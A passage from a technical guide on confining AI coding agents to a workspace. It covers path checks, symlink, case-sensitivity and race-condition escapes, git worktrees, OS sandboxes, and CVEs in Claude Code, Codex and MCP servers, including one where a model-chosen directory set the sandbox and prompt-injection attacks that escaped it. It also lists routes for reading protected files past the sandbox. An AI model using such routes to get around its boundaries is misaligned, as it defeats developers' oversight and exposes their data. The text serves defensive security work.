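The harness can collapse these parts before it compares, which turns the third path into /work/site-internal/plan.md. But if it works only on the text, it can get the wrong answer when a link comes before the "..". For example, if /work/site/shared links to /work/site-internal, collapsing the text of /work/site/shared/../payroll/june.csv gives /work/site/payroll/june.csv, which appears to be in the workspace. The operating system follows the link first, then goes up to /work and opens /work/payroll/june.csv. A harness that checks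 the collapsed path but passes the original to the operating system therefore opens a file it did not check.

Collapsing text also doesn't help with the fourth row, which contains no dots. Git can store symbolic links in a repository, so a clone may contain links that neither the agent nor the developer created. Beber reported this error in the Filesystem server too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access to unintended files through links inside allowed folders. Claude Code had a similar flaw when creating extra working folders for parallel sessions. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.212 followed a link committed at one of the paths they used and could create files outside the repository. Claude Code now refuses and names the linked path.

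The databases differ slightly on which versions of the Filesystem server fix the two flaws. GitLab recommends version 2025.7.1 for both. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, also lists 0.6.4, from the older numbering, as a fix (*CVE-2025-53110*, 2025; *CVE-2025-53109*, 2025). Version 2025.7.1 or later has both fixes according to either database.

If the harness resolves links in the requested path, it must also resolve them in the workspace path. Otherwise the last row fails, because the request resolves to `/data/work/site/footer.html` while the workspace is still `/work/site`, and the agent can't open the file it needs to repair. Comparing two canonical paths avoids this. A canonical path is the single absolute path of a file after the harness has resolved all links and relative parts. The lecture slides from UT Austin give the rule as "Resolve the object before checking the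 boundary", and the example function resolves the allowed folder first.

The complete check then has these steps:

1. When the developer makes the grant, resolve the workspace folder and save its canonical path.
2. For each request, join a relative path to the working directory of the tool that will open it.
3. Resolve the path from left to right, following each link and applying each ".." where it occurs.
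4. Split both paths at the separators and compare the parts. The request must begin with all the parts of the workspace path, so "site-internal" doesn't match "site".
5. Refuse any path that the harness can't resolve.

Saving the workspace's canonical path in the first step matters if the agent can write to /work. If the harness resolved "/work/site" each time it checked a path, a process could replace that folder with a link to /work/payroll, and the agent's permission would then apply to /work/payroll.

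New files complicate the third step, since a file that doesn't exist has no canonical path yet. A common solution is to resolve the parent folder and add the new name, but this is safe only if the name is unused. Suppose /work/site/report.md is a link to a missing file in /work/site-internal. A function that resolves paths may return a "not found" error, as it would for an unused name, and the harness would then approve the path based on its parent folder. An ordinary write would follow the link and create the file in the internal repository. The harness therefore has to check whether the last part of the path is a link before treating it as a new file.

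Even the complete check can't detect a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. If someone gives the payroll spreadsheet a second name in /work/site, that name is canonical and lies in the workspace. Git doesn't store hard links, so a clone can't introduce one, but a process with access to both folders can create one if they are on the same disk.

### When the check is missing or incomplete

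The server mcp-server-git, which lets agents run Git operations through MCP, had a simpler problem. Users could start it with a setting meant to restrict it to one repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), versions before 2025.12.18 did not check the repository path in later tool calls against that setting. A server set to allow only /work/site would have accepted a call naming /work/payroll, even without a similar folder name, ".." or a symbolic link.

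The fix follows links to resolve both the configured repository and the requested path, then checks that the path is inside the repository before any Git operation. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists 2025.12.17 rather than 2025.12.18 as the first fixed version, so 2025.12.18 is the safer choice.

In June 2026, nearly a year after the Filesystem advisories, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presented a path check that only collapses and compares text. The check is part of Rel(AI)Build, a program that adds fixed rules to existing harnesses. It removes the project's root from the path, collapses the relative parts, rejects the path if any ".." remains, and accepts it if it starts with one of the agent's allowed paths.

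As published, the check doesn't resolve links. If an agent may write to "docs" and docs/shared is a link to /work/site-internal, the path docs/shared/plan.md passes the check. The pseudocode also doesn't add a slash to the end of an entry, so an entry for "docs" covers "docs-private" too unless it was written with a slash at the end. The actual program may do more than the pseudocode, but Madatha's prose description has the same steps.

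The check also applies to only one of five permission levels, "scribe", which is for agents that write documentation or scan files. These agents have no shell, so they can't easily create a link, though a repository can already contain one. At the "specialist" level, which includes coding agents, the function returns without comparing anything, so it can't serve as a workspace boundary for the agent repairing acme's footer.

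Madatha reports that the function rejects paths disguised with "..", and rates the remaining risk of privilege escalation as low, partly because of this defence. The reported tests don't include a link or a folder with a similar name. Madatha describes the tests as confirming only that hand-written detectors match inputs made for them to detect.

### Capital letters

On most Macs and Windows machines, /work/site and /work/Site are the same folder. On Linux they are usually two different folders.

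On a Mac, as with repository names, a request can get past a deny list by using different capitals. If the developer allows everything in /work but denies /work/payroll, a request for /work/Payroll doesn't match the deny rule, though it can open the same folder. According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Any harness that uses this order moves on to the more permissive rules when a deny rule fails to match.

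Converting both paths to lower case works on a typical Mac but creates a new error on Linux, where a grant for /work/site would then also cover an unrelated /work/Site. The harness can't tell from the operating system alone whether to ignore case, because a Mac's disk can be case-sensitive or not, and Windows can set case sensitivity for individual folders. Resolving the paths may not remove differences in case either, since some functions keep the capitals that the caller typed.

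The harness can compare the numbers the operating system uses to identify a disk and each file or folder on it, instead of comparing the spelling of paths, much as it can use GitHub's numeric identifiers for repositories. Starting from the requested file, it moves up through the parent folders until it finds one with the same numbers as the workspace. If it reaches the top without a match, it refuses the request.

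### The gap between check and use

If a harness resolves a path and then opens the file by name, the operating system resolves the path a second time. Suppose the agent asks to edit /work/site/drafts/footer.html, and the harness finds that the file is in the workspace. Before the harness opens the file, another process replaces the "drafts" folder with a link to /work/site-internal/drafts. The editing tool then changes a file in the internal repository, even though the check was correct when it ran.

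The other process could be a test script that the agent left running, or a second agent in the same folder. Switching branches can have the same effect without anyone intending harm, if one branch contains a folder where another contains a link. The gap between checking the path and opening the file is usually a small fraction of a second, but it can grow to minutes if the harness waits in between for the developer to approve a prompt.

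Repeating the check after approval shortens the gap but doesn't close it. A harness can do better by opening the file first. The operating system returns a handle, a reference that keeps pointing to the same open file even if someone changes where the path leads. The harness then checks the location of that open file, and reads or writes through the handle only if the file is in the workspace. In this respect, the handle works like Hardy's capability. The harness must open existing files without emptying them, or it could erase a file before checking whether the agent has a right to it.

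Checking a file's location after opening it doesn't work as well for creating files, because opening a new file already creates it. Linux can open a path beneath a given folder and refuse any step that leads out of it. This checks and opens the path in a single operation, so the harness doesn't need a separate comparison.

The same problem can arise when a developer resumes a session days later. If a Claude Code session ended in an extra working folder, Claude Code rechecks that the folder is separate from the main checkout before returning to it. If the check fails, an interactive session shows a message and continues outside the folder, while a non-interactive one stops with an error.

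### Paths inside shell commands

A file tool receives its path in a separate argument, but a shell command arrives as one string. To find the paths in it, the harness has to predict what the shell and the programs it starts will do. The shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with lists of matching names. It can also run one command and insert the output into another. If the string starts by changing to another folder, every relative path after that is resolved from the new folder.

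Programs also interpret the same argument differently. The option "-C" takes a folder in git and a number of lines in grep. The meaning of ".." can vary too. After entering a folder through a symbolic link, "cd .." normally returns to the folder that contains the link, while "cat ../plan.md" reads from the parent of the folder that the link points to. And when a command runs a script, the paths it uses may not appear in the command string.

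Shells also differ in syntax, which led to a flaw in Claude Code. ZSH, the default shell on Macs, has its own syntax for redirects, which send a command's output to a file. Some of these redirects overwrite an existing file despite a setting that normally protects it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reports that Claude Code's validation of Bash commands parsed this ZSH syntax wrongly, so a command could write outside the working directory without a permission prompt. The attack worked only if the user was running ZSH and the attacker could put untrusted content into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.74.

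Comparing canonical paths wouldn't have helped, because the validator has to recognise a destination before it can be compared. A harness could reduce this risk by running every command in one fixed shell and parsing it with that shell's grammar, but it would still have to handle variables and scripts.

According to the UT Austin slides, rules that deny commands based on their text protect against accidents but not against a determined process. For example, a rule that blocks commands starting with "rm -rf" doesn't stop a script that deletes the same files, or a command that passes the deletion to a second shell.

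Text matching is safer when a failure to match leaves the stricter limit in place. Claude Code's users can list commands that may run outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic, a chain of commands runs outside only if every command in it matches the list, and a redirect, a change of folder or an inserted command keeps the whole chain in the sandbox. If an unusual command is parsed incorrectly, the likely result is a failed build, whereas the same error with a deny rule can let the command through. It therefore makes sense to have the operating system enforce the limits on shell commands, and to use the commands' text mainly to decide when to ask the developer.

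### Git worktrees

So far, each acme repository has had one folder, but Git allows more. A worktree is an additional working folder for the same repository, with its own files and branch. Developers use worktrees to run several agents at once. For example, one agent can repair the footer in /work/site-footer while another updates the menu in /work/site.

A normal checkout keeps its history and settings in a hidden folder called .git. A worktree instead has a small text file called .git, which points to a private folder inside the main checkout. According to Git's documentation, the private folder usually takes the worktree's name, so the footer worktree's folder would be /work/site/.git/worktrees/site-footer. In that folder, a file called commondir gives the location of the shared repository data, and the documentation describes the worktree's own data as incomplete without that shared data.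 Another file, gitdir, records the path back to the worktree.

If the harness limits the footer agent to /work/site-footer, the agent can edit the page but can't commit the change, because a commit writes to /work/site/.git. To allow commits, the harness has to give the agent access to files outside its folder. Access to all of .git would also let the agent alter the branches used by the menu agent and change the repository's settings, some of which specify programs that Git will run.

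Because of this last risk, Anthropic's Claude Code skips filter drivers when it creates a worktree. Filter drivers are commands in the repository's settings that transform files as Git checks them out, and the agent or anything else able to write to the repository could have put them there. Versions before 2.1.247 ran them.

Other harnesses find the extra folders automatically. Docs.rs' *clash 0.5.5* documents a permission program that detects a worktree and works out which Git folders its sandboxed processes need. This is convenient, but it means that part of the boundary depends on files in the repository, which a stranger may have written.

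Before Claude Code works in a new folder, it asks whether the user trusts the contents, because a project's settings can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code read the commondir file to decide whether the folder belonged to a repository the user already trusted, but didn't validate the file's contents. A malicious repository could name a trusted location in that file, and its hooks would then run without Claude Code asking the user. The attack worked only if the user cloned the repository and ran Claude Code in it, and if the attacker knew or guessed a path the user had trusted. The flaw affected versions from 2.1.63 until it was fixed in 2.1.84.

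If a folder's .git file identifies it as a worktree of /work/site, a harness can check this by looking in /work/site/.git for a gitdir file that points back to the folder. Someone who supplies only the cloned folder can't write that gitdir file.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a later flaw in Claude Code, which allowed worktrees named ".git" and let a session move to worktrees outside the sandbox. With symbolic links and a Git feature that runs a program to look for changed files, an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox. To do this reliably, the attacker needed the user to clone a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it. Version 2.1.163 includes the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) appeared on 29 June, but GitLab's entry is dated 24 July, so a team that relied only on GitLab's database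 may have heard of the flaw more than three weeks late.

Worktrees also make containment ambiguous. Claude Code puts them in .claude/worktrees inside the main checkout by default, so a file in the footer worktree is also inside /work/site. If the check uses /work/site as the menu agent's workspace, that agent can edit the footer agent's files. To keep the two agents separate, the harness has to find the innermost working folder that contains a file and compare that folder with the grant.

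Anthropic describes four checks that Claude Code applies to a session isolated in a worktree:

- It blocks file edits in the main checkout.
- It blocks shell commands whose working directory is the main checkout, or might be.
- It blocks commands that redirect Git there through an option, a variable or a change of folder.
- It blocks commands whose text doesn't allow it to verify where Git will act, and tells the agent how to rewrite them more plainly.

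Users can't turn off the last check. The agent may need a few extra attempts as a result, but the check doesn't rely on a guess about what an unclear command will do. An agent can still copy a file into the main checkout with "cp" or a redirect, because the checks don't track which files a shell command writes. Anthropic leaves those commands to the ordinary permission and sandbox settings. Only the working-directory check applies to PowerShell.

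The harness and its tools can also have different working folders. codescout's *Git Worktree Support*, the documentation for an MCP server with code-editing tools, warns that the server's working folder doesn't change when Claude Code moves into a worktree. Its tools keep writing to the main checkout, without an error, because the same relative path exists in both folders. The agent has to give the server the worktree's path before writing anything. Otherwise, a boundary check that joined relative paths to the harness's working directory would approve one file and the server would change another.

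Even a correct path check doesn't identify the repository. Suppose someone has created a worktree of acme/payroll at /work/site/tmp. The repaired mcp-server-git check, as its advisory describes it, would accept this folder because it is in the workspace. But Git would follow the worktree's pointer to the payroll repository and show that repository's history. If the grant is for a repository, the harness should also use Git to find the folder's shared data and compare that location with the one saved for acme/site.

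A strict folder rule is hard to combine with full worktree support. In Claude Code, turning on the setting that blocks writes outside the working directories removes the agent's tools for entering and leaving worktrees, though the user can still start the whole session in a worktree.

Giving each agent a separate clone avoids a shared .git folder. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes a clone mode in which the agent works in its own clone inside the sandbox rather than in a worktree linked to the developer's checkout. The agent can read the original but not change it, and its own changes stay in the sandbox until the developer fetches them or the agent pushes them to a remote repository. A clone uses more disk space and has to fetch other people's changes separately, but the agent can commit without writing to the developer's .git folder. Two tasks in the same clone would still share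 its .git folder.

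## Enforcing the workspace boundary in the operating system

A harness that checks a shell command has to predict which files the command will open. Programs open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the harness passes the boundary to the kernel before starting a command, the kernel can block each forbidden file when a program tries to open it, without having to predict anything.

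The kernel can stop a test for acme/site from opening /work/payroll/june.csv, because the test inherits the restrictions of the shell that launched it. Any program the test starts inherits them too. The kernel applies the rule to the file it reaches after following every link, so another process can't insert a link between the check and the opening.

### What each mechanism attaches its rule to

Linux can give a process its own view of the file system, called a mount namespace. A tool such as bubblewrap builds this view from folders that the harness selects, making each one writable or read-only, and leaves out the rest. If it leaves out /work/payroll, a program inside that tries to open the folder gets the same error as if it didn't exist. A symbolic link from /work/site to the payroll folder doesn't work either, because the kernel follows links within the same view.

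A mount needs an existing file or folder to attach to, so files that don't exist yet are hard to protect with one. Claude Code's sandbox has to stop commands from creating certain settings files. According to Anthropic, it does this on Linux by putting an empty read-only placeholder at each path while a command runs. If the session is killed before the placeholders are removed, Claude Code can't save settings at those paths later.

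Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process restrict itself before it starts a command. The process opens a folder, passes the handle to the kernel and lists the operations to permit there. The kernel then refuses those operations everywhere else. The process and its descendants can add restrictions later but can't remove any. The rule is attached to the folder itself, so it still holds after someone renames the folder.

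However, Landlock's rules are designed to grant access, not to make exceptions within a grant. To keep `.git` read-only in a writable `/work/site`, a harness would have to grant write access to each of the other files and folders separately, and the agent then couldn't create a new file at the top level of `/work/site`. Codex used to rely on Landlock but moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

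On a Mac, Seatbelt checks the resolved path against a list of rules each time a program uses a file, so it can protect files that don't exist yet. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate package that can confine the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic says the runtime's built-in write protections on a Mac cover repositories that the agent creates during the session, but on Linux the runtime builds its list of protected paths once, at launch, so a repository cloned later isn't covered.

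Seatbelt's rules identify folders by path, so a rule applies to whatever folder is at that path at the time, much as an allowlist entry for acme/site applies to whichever repository has that name. The rules also have to use the resolved path. On a Mac, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a rule that names only /tmp won't match.

Linux can open a file relative to a given folder and refuse any path that steps outside it. This directory-relative opening suits the harness's own file tools, which may run outside the sandbox. In this mode, Linux also refuses any symbolic link whose target is an absolute path, even if that target is inside the folder, so some legitimate projects may need changes.

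| Mechanism | What the rule is attached to | Programs it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Folders selected at launch | The command and everything it starts | Handles files created later poorly |
| Landlock | A folder, through an open handle | The process that restricts itself and everything it starts afterwards | Can't easily exclude part of a permitted folder; doesn't hide a known file's size or dates |
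| Seatbelt | The resolved path at each access | The command and everything it starts | Follows the path, even if a different folder now has it |
| Directory-relative opening | An open handle to a folder | Only the tool that opens files this way | Has no effect on scripts that the tool starts |

Like the harness's path check, none of the three Linux mechanisms detects a hard link that someone created in the workspace beforehand.

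The kernel's restrictions also apply only to the command and its descendants, so a program that was already running can act for the agent with its own, wider access. For example, Docker's background service accepts requests through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file. If the sandbox lets the agent use that socket, the agent can have the service open /work/payroll. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively gives access to the whole host system. On Macs, Anthropic's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control one another, because a command could use them to launch an application outside the sandbox.

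### Default limits in Claude Code and Codex

Both products apply these mechanisms to commands on the developer's own machine. The table gives the defaults that Anthropic and OpenAI document. For Codex, it shows the mode recommended for folders under version control, not the read-only mode recommended for other folders.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
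| Mechanism | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on Macs, none on native Windows | Bubblewrap and a filter on system calls on Linux, Seatbelt on Macs, a separate sandbox on native Windows |
| Writing | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The current folder and temporary folders such as /tmp |
| Reading | The whole computer, except certain folders | No limit stated |
| Network | No host permitted in advance | Off |
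| The workspace's .git folder | Writable, except for hooks and settings | Read-only |

Claude Code's sandbox lets the footer agent write from its worktree to the main checkout's shared .git folder, so the agent can commit, but it could also alter the menu agent's branch. Codex follows the pointer in the worktree's .git file and protects the shared folder too, so the agent can't commit without leaving the sandbox, and leaving requires approval by default.

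Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. If a required package is missing or the platform doesn't support sandboxing, it runs commands unsandboxed by default, though the user can set it to exit instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. In manual permission mode, the developer is prompted to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. A developer who once allowed all "curl" commands may not expect that rule to let them run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns these retries off.

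Some tools don't work in the sandbox, so users can exempt them by name. Anthropic's example is Docker Compose, which starts containers according to a file in the project. An agent in the sandbox could edit that file, and the exempted command would then apply the edits outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

When a developer turns on network access in Codex, commands can connect to any host by default. If she also enables a separate proxy feature, they can reach only the hosts she permits.

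### Neighbouring checkouts that remain readable

With Claude Code's default sandbox, the agent repairing the footer can't change /work/payroll from the shell, but it can print every file there. The same is probably true of Codex, since OpenAI describes default limits on writing and network access but mentions none on reading.

Turning off the network doesn't fully solve this. As Anthropic notes, whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox. The agent could also copy a salary into a file in /work/site, and the developer could later push that file to the public repository.

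Allowing reads everywhere is convenient because programs need files from all over the machine, including system libraries, language runtimes and package caches. Builds fail when a developer blocks too many of these reads.

Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. For shell commands, it covers home directories, mounted volumes and other places that hold users' files. The acme checkouts are in /work, which isn't a home directory, so the developer should test the setting by asking the agent to read a harmless file in /work/payroll. She can also deny reads for all of /work in the sandbox settings and allow them again for /work/site, because the narrower rule takes precedence.

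A deny rule in the permission system is more thorough, because Claude Code uses it when building the sandbox and also applies it to the built-in file tools, which the sandbox doesn't cover. Neither the sandbox nor the deny rule covers hooks and local MCP servers. To restrict those too, the developer can run all of Claude Code in a container that includes /work/site but neither of the other checkouts.

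Codex has newer permission profiles, still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile as a set of rules that mark paths as "read", "write" or "deny". One built-in entry covers the system files that common tools need. A profile that permits only those files and /work/site should leave /work/payroll unreadable, even though it doesn't name that directory.

If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an older sandbox setting, Codex ignores the profile and uses the older settings, including their read access.

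### CVE-2025-59532: when the model chose the boundary

The kernel enforces whatever boundary the harness supplies, even if that boundary is wrong. A flaw in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, let the model influence the boundary. OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a copy of the advisory published on 19 September 2025, explains that Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the folder where the sandbox permits writing.

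If the developer started Codex in /work/site and the model proposed a command with /work/payroll as its working directory, Codex could build the sandbox around /work/payroll. The kernel would then enforce that sandbox correctly and allow changes to the payroll files. This flaw allowed writes and commands wherever the Codex process had permission, but network access stayed blocked.

NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same account. The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, and GitHub rated it 8.6 out of 10. Version 0.39.0 resolves the path and bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. Users of the code editor extension needed version 0.4.12.

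The agent must be able to choose the folder a command runs in, since many commands work only in a particular subfolder. But it must not set its own boundary. The harness should take the boundary from the user or an administrator, fix it before the model produces any output, and check that the folder the model chooses is inside it.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, hooks and MCP configuration, even in folders where the agent can write. Otherwise, Anthropic explains, a command could give itself permissions or add a program that later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic also doesn't let a project's settings switch off the file-system limits, because someone other than the user may have written those settings. Before version 2.1.285, however, a project could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them in her own settings.

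People can also make the boundary too wide. If the developer starts the repaired Codex in /work, all three checkouts become writable. OpenAI's account of how it uses Codex internally includes a configuration that makes the whole ~/development folder writable. This configuration avoids many approval prompts and still protects the rest of the machine, but it doesn't separate the projects in that folder from one another.

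Permission profiles can also grow without anyone noticing, because Codex combines entries for the same profile from several configuration files. If the company's file lists /work/site and the developer's own file adds /work/site-internal, the agent can access both, although neither file lists both.

### What the limits cost in completed work

Restricted agents complete fewer tasks and cost more to run, which gives developers a reason to widen these boundaries. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds operating-system restrictions to Terminal-Bench, an existing set of command-line tasks. The paper tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks, three times under each of three policies. The strictest policy is named after NIST, the US standards body whose catalogue of security controls guided its design.

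| Policy | Network | File system | Privilege | Success on the 82 tasks possible under every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Open | Writable | Administrator | 72.5% |
| Non-root | Open | No added limits | Ordinary user | 66.9% |
| NIST-derived high | 205 permitted domains | Read-only outside a small set of folders | Ordinary user who can't gain more rights | 65.1% |

The other seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy, for example because they require the agent to install a program in a protected folder. With those included, every combination's success rate fell under that policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most, from $46.20 to $123.49 for the full set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Davidovich and colleagues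 advise against treating these differences as a ranking because there were only three trials per task.

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 tasks. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs as an ordinary user already, so the loss from adding a workspace boundary there may be smaller than the overall figures. The strictest policy tightens all three kinds of limit together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the file-system rules. As a hint of their relative effects, 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records of blocked actions ran into the network limits, 283 into the privilege limits and 158 into the file-system limits.

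The losses were concentrated in 32 tasks whose published solutions no longer worked under the strictest policy. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A team could therefore run its ordinary build and tests inside the sandbox before assigning work to an agent. If they fail there, the agent will probably struggle too.

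Agents rarely gave up when blocked. Early stops rose from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, and most of the added failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. In one compilation task, GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded in 84% of 100 runs under the strict policy, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. Blocked agents typically rebuilt the missing tools from source or found substitute data. They received only ordinary system errors, with no explanation of the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clear message from the harness would have saved some of this effort.

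Boundary-Bench also does not measure the downsides of fully protecting a neighbouring checkout, because even its strictest policy prevents changes outside the permitted folders but allows reading everywhere. The policy permits access to github.com, which hosts all three acme repositories. An agent could therefore have read /work/payroll and, with a suitable token, published the contents on acme/site.

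### When the build needs files that the agent must not see

Hiding a folder from the agent's shell also hides it from every program the shell starts, which is useful unless one of those programs needs the folder. Roy (2026) describes such a case in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*. He uses Claude Code at the University of Iowa to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed models of materials and chemical reactions. The agent must not read these files, because their text would then leave the machine. But the compiler has to read them to build the program, and the agent needs the compiler's error messages to correct its own changes.

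Roy's arrangement combines a container, Claude Code's permission rules, its sandbox, and an instruction file listing the files the agent should avoid. The container doesn't help with the protected files because they are in the project folder, which the agent needs. The instruction file can state the rule exactly but can't enforce it. The permission rules and the sandbox can each refuse some reads, but neither can distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's, because the compiler runs under the same user account as the agent and as a descendant of the agent's shell.

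Roy listed fifteen ways for the protected text to reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox both cover two of them, the sandbox alone covers seven, and the permission rules alone cover one, the built-in file-reading tool. Neither covers the remaining five:

- a build recipe that prints the file
- an MCP server that reads it
- a hook that reads it
- the compiler in a mode that prints source code instead of compiling it
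- Git, when it retrieves an old version from the repository's history

The Git route works because the sandbox's rules apply to the file that a program opens. Git shows an old version by reading its own database in .git, so a rule that protects the working copy never applies. The compiler route works because the sandbox can let the build read the protected files only by exempting the build's commands by name, and the exemption applies whatever options the agent adds to those commands.

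Roy saw two of the fifteen reads in the table of routes refused in practice, on a decoy copy, and classified the other thirteen from the rules, the documentation and the behaviour of the shell. No one else checked the classification, and it applies to one configuration.

Roy's deny list shows how hard it is to block reads by command name. Over five weeks, four revisions took it from 14 rules to 586. The first three added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it had to fix an omission. Fifteen commands had been blocked for a protected folder but not for a single protected file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, so that each file gets the same list of blocked commands.

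He also searched seven weeks of session records and found 64 refused commands. Only four concerned the protected files. Of the rest, 28 involved other limits on where the agent could act, 26 involved deletion or other destructive commands, five were deliberate tests, and one fitted no category. In 54 of the 64 cases, the agent had joined several commands together and the harness refused them all because of one. For example, when the agent tried to delete an old build folder, the harness also blocked the harmless commands that would have created a new one.

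These records show that matching command text can interrupt ordinary work. They do not show how well it protects the files, because a successful read of a protected file would not have been counted as a refusal. The search also excluded refusals by the built-in file tools, and Roy's sorting method could have placed some attempts to read protected files in other categories.

An administrator could do better with SELinux, a Linux security system that can change a process's permissions when it starts a particular program. The kernel could then let the compiler read the file but not the agent's shell. The agent could still use the compiler to print the file, so someone would also have to control what the compiler returns. An ordinary error message may quote a line of protected source, and the finished program contains the models' numerical constants. Roy accepts both disclosures because the agent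 couldn't do its job otherwise.

Roy suggests putting the protected files under a second user account, which runs a fixed build recipe for the agent. The agent submits a version of its own code and receives a filtered result. If acme/site depended on private code in acme/site-internal, a build service could combine the two in the same way, and the agent's machine would need only /work/site. The filter has to be strict, since a full error message can reveal protected source, but a bare "failed" gives the agent little help. Roy recommends this arrangement when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. In his own project, the protected files may still be changing, and the agent would lose the quick cycle of editing and compiling that made it useful.

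## Detecting access that does not match the grant

A developer can set a boundary wrongly, overlook a credential, or forget to grant something the task needs. A program can look for these mistakes by comparing lists.

### Three mismatches

Let G be the grant, R everything the agent can reach, Q everything it requests, and N everything the task needs. Each is a list of pairs of a resource and an operation, such as "read acme/site". R \ G means the items in R that are not in G.

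| Mismatch | Set | Example in the footer repair | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess reach | R \ G | The developer's login can open acme/payroll | Before the run, list what every available credential can open |
| Request outside the grant | Q \ G | The agent tries to read acme/site-internal | During the run, compare each request with the grant |
| Missing access | N \ G | The footer's template is in acme/site-internal | Try the build and tests with only the granted access |

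When a credential gives an agent more access than the grant allows, nothing visibly fails. The excess matters most when the agent requests something outside the grant, because the credential will allow the request and only another check can stop it.

A request can be outside the grant and still be necessary. If the footer's template really is in acme/site-internal, the agent was right that it needed the file, and the developer has to decide whether to provide it. The agent would not need access to acme/payroll to work on the footer.

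Missing access is the hardest mismatch to detect because nobody has a full list of needs at the start. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each benchmark task's reference solution under their strictest policy to find which tasks it had made impossible. If the solution failed, they tried to write another that obeyed the policy. They classed a task as blocked by design only when the policy forbade an action that the task itself required. A developer has no reference solution for new work, but she can at least build and test the unchanged project under the grant, where any failure can't be due to the agent's changes.

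### Before the run

The harness first lists the repositories that each credential can open and removes those covered by the grant. It ignores read access to public repositories, which everyone has. The list has to cover every credential the agent's processes could use, such as the MCP server's token, the login stored by gh and anything saved in Git's credential manager. The harness also compares the operations each credential allows with those granted, since a token for the right repository may still allow too much.

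Even a careful experimenter can overlook a credential. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran coding agents in containers that could connect only to the model's maker and a local mock service, but left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four keys when it listed its environment, though no agent used a key for any company other than its own model's maker.

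Next, the harness checks that the folder belongs to the granted repository. It gets the final push address from Git, looks up the repository on GitHub, and compares the owner and repository identifiers with those saved in the grant.

The last check is to attempt an action outside the grant and confirm that it fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testing a permitted action as well as a forbidden one, because a permitted action that succeeds doesn't show what else the identity can do, and a refusal doesn't show that the permitted work will succeed. It also recommends repeating both tests after any change to a role, scope, delegation path or tool endpoint.

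GitHub also returns "404 Not Found" for a repository that doesn't exist, so if the developer mistypes the forbidden repository's name, the test will pass whatever the token covers. To rule this out, she should first open the same address with an account that has access. She should also use a private repository that contains nothing sensitive, so that a failed test doesn't expose payroll data.

Suppose she grants the footer agent permission to read acme/site and push a branch there. She gives the MCP server a fine-grained token for acme/site and creates a private test repository, acme/fence, with one harmless file. The file opens in her browser. The MCP server gets a 404 for it, as it should, but gh in the agent's shell prints the file, because gh still has her full login. She signs out of gh and repeats the test, which now passes. She forgets that Git's credential manager contains an old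 classic token.

### During the run

For each request, the gateway or harness should record the resource as the agent named it, the resource that this name led to, and the decision. The requested name helps to explain the agent's mistake, while the resolved identifier shows what was at stake. Part of the log for the footer session might read:

| Requested | Resolved to | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
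| Read acme/site | Owner 5000, repository 7001 | Allow | In the grant |
| Read acme/site-internal | Owner 5000, repository 7002 | Refuse | Outside the grant |
| Read acme/site_internal | Nothing | Refuse | Outside the grant |
| Read globex/wages | Owner 5000, repository 7003 | Refuse | Outside the grant |
| Push a branch to "origin" | Owner 5000, repository 7001 | Allow | In the grant |

The third line looks like another spelling of the second. The fourth came from an old link in a code comment, and only the identifier shows that the link now leads to acme/payroll. To fill in the second column for refused requests, the gateway needs a credential that can look up those repositories. With the task's narrow token, it would get a 404 and could record only the name.

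The agent must not be able to alter the log. Dhuri judged every run from records that the agents couldn't change and treated their final messages only as claims. Dhuri's gateway recorded each request's method, path and matching rule, and whether the request carried a credential, but never the credential itself.

One source of records is rarely enough. In their benchmark of overeager actions, Qu and colleagues first considered intercepting shell commands such as rm and git. That alone would have missed the agents' built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files, which don't use the shell. They therefore added each agent's event stream and compared the files before and after every run.

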